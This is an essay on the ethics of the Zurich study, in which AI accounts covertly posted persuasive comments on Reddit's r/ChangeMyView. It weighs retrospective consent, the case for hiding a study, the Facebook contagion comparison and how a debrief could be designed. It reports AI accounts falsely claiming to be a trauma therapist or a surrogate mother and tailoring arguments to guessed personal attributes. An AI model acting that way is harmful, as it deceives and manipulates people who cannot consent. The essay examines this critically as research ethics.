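Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, set out the usual conditions for studying people when researchers can't ask for consent beforehand in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025). The study should carry only the kinds of risk people face in daily life. Its question should be one that no other scientific method can answer, and the answer should be important enough to justify the lack of consent. The researchers should then tell people about the study as soon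 as possible, explain why they didn't ask, and let them withdraw their data.

Hurst adds that research in a community needs permission from whoever is responsible for that community. Researchers ask a school before studying it, and she thinks the Zurich team should have asked the moderators first too. She also thinks the AI's claim to be a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she might not have foreseen that claim if she had reviewed the plan.

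Withdrawal is simplest when people have already agreed to take part. In *Cooperation in Online Conversations*, participants signed a consent form, had a conversation with what they thought was an AI, and learned in the debrief that it wasn't one. They could ask the researchers to remove their contribution, and one person did. The others may have been content with the deception, or they may have found it too much trouble to write in, so leaving their data in the study doesn't show that they endorsed its method.

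Retrospective consent also gives people less control than prior consent, because someone asked afterwards can refuse the use of their data but not the experience itself. If a poster had described their own abuse to a supposed abuse survivor, deleting the exchange from the dataset wouldn't undo the disclosure.

If researchers ask for permission afterwards, the conversation may also have influenced the answer. A poster who is pleased with their new view may forgive how they came to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found something similar in their campaign study, where people who already supported a policy rated the hidden persuasion as more acceptable. Carroll and colleagues describe an extreme case in which Alice comes to approve of her unhealthy diet. Asking people before the study avoids this problem because the AI hasn't yet influenced them.

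Some of the people affected can't give permission, because anyone could read the AI's comments and readers who never replied left no name to contact. They also have no data to withdraw. The comments harmed the forum as a whole too, and members can't consent to that harm individually. Sarah Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

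Refusing afterward can also seem pointless, since the study is already over. By the time the forum's users heard of the Zurich experiment, the researchers had analyzed the data and shared the results. MacGregor thought consent matters so much partly because "it's hard to have common ground after the fact".

### The case for concealing a study

The best argument for the Zurich experiment is that people behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Propagandists don't ask for consent, and the public needs to know whether AI can change minds on a public forum without anyone noticing. The researchers argued that a study of paid volunteers in an artificial setting can't show this. They also pointed out that the posters had asked for arguments against their views. The AI accounts wrote 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily posts.

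Later evidence supports the claim that open and hidden persuasion can have very different effects. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. One argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing its aim. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much, so an estimate of the danger of hidden persuasion based on open conversations would have been far too high. The hidden chatbot also argued only when the topic came up, so people's awareness of the persuasion doesn't explain the whole difference.

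But this argument justifies only some of what the Zurich team did. Kalla could study hidden persuasion with a chatbot built for the experiment, without posting as invented people in a public forum. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants gave informed consent to a study but didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, whose debrief about invented COVID-19 stories worked well, defend some deception in misinformation research in a 2023 article quoted by Swissinfo. They would still tell people at the start that they are taking part in research and ask for explicit consent to use their data.

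None of these designs fully reproduces the situation of an unsuspecting forum user. A researcher who thinks the difference is important enough has a reasonable case for not asking each user for consent. The case for not asking the moderators is much weaker. They have worked with other researchers, and although they said they would have declined this study, expecting a refusal is a poor reason not to ask them.

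The defense also depends on how much people could learn from the study. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told Ho that research of high social value can justify deception. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss cantonal research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics." The Zurich study compared an AI that could invent a life story with people who mostly couldn't, so it did not settle the question that was meant to justify the deception.

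### Comparison with Facebook's emotional contagion study

Several scholars compared the case with an earlier experiment by Facebook. For one week in 2012, the company altered some users' News Feeds to find out whether seeing more positive or more negative posts would change what they wrote. The effect was small. Academics, lawyers and politicians criticized the study in 2014, and Facebook later admitted that it had conducted it the wrong way.

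Facebook's users hadn't agreed to take part in its experiment either, but the posts they saw came from real friends. Casey Fiesler, who studies ethics in online communities, told The Atlantic that the Reddit case "felt a lot more personal". People on r/ChangeMyView had explained their opinions to someone who seemed to be listening and who, in some cases, claimed to have suffered.

The two cases also differ in what a debrief could have measured. Someone whose posts were slightly gloomier for a week has no particular belief to accept or reject, so Facebook could have asked its users about the method but little else. On r/ChangeMyView, each delta identifies a person, a stated view and the comment that changed it, so the Zurich team could have asked much more precise questions if it had contacted people one by one.

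### What a field debrief would need

Researchers have to prepare a usable debrief before the experiment. They would agree on the study and the wording of the debrief with the moderators, who could refuse. They would also store a copy of every exchange, so that people could still read and judge the AI's comments if the platform found out about them and deleted them, as Reddit did.

The researchers would then contact each person privately within days, before any public announcement. Otherwise people would be answering after reading hundreds of angry comments. For the surrogacy example, the message might read:

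> Last week, you awarded a delta to a comment on your post about paid surrogacy. An AI wrote that comment for a research study. We did not ask you beforehand because we wanted to see how people respond when they don't expect an AI. In the comment, the AI falsely claimed to have been a surrogate mother. It also had a computer's guess at your age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. You can read the comment and everything we hold about you on the next page.

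The questions about the belief, the method and the reasons for the person's present view can come next. Everyone whose post received an AI comment should get them, since some people change their minds without saying so. The first sentence should be different for people who didn't award a delta.

Researchers need to ask separately for permission to use the data, and refusals can skew the results. Suppose 50 of 100 people accept the method and 50 reject it. If 30 of those who reject it withdraw all their data, the published acceptance rate would be 50 out of 70, or 71%, instead of 50%. The researchers can't keep those answers against people's wishes, but they can ask anyone who withdraws their other data whether an anonymous "accept" or "reject" may still be counted. They can also report how many people withdrew.

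People who don't reply leave a larger gap. If 60 of the 137 people behind the deltas answered, and 36 of them still held the new view, the share of all 137 who still held it could be anywhere from 26% to 82%.

The researchers could ask a random half of the people for their current view at the start of the message, a minute before they read the explanation, and ask the other half after it. Comparing the two halves would allow for people who would have changed their minds back anyway. The researchers could also ask the same question of people who had awarded deltas to human commenters in the same weeks, to learn how long such changes usually last.

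The Zurich experiment was too small to make this comparison precisely, even if everyone replied. Suppose 80% of those asked before the explanation still hold the new view, compared with 60% of those asked after it. With about 68 people in each half, the 95% interval for the 20-point difference runs from 5 to 35 points. If only 30 people in each half reply, it runs from −3 to 43 points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller drop, from 80% to 70%, the researchers would need answers from about 290 people in each half. That total is more than four times the number of persuaded people the 137 deltas could represent. At the same success rate, the AI would have had to write about 7,500 comments to people who didn't know they were in a study, so getting more precise ratings from the debrief would have meant deceiving many more people.
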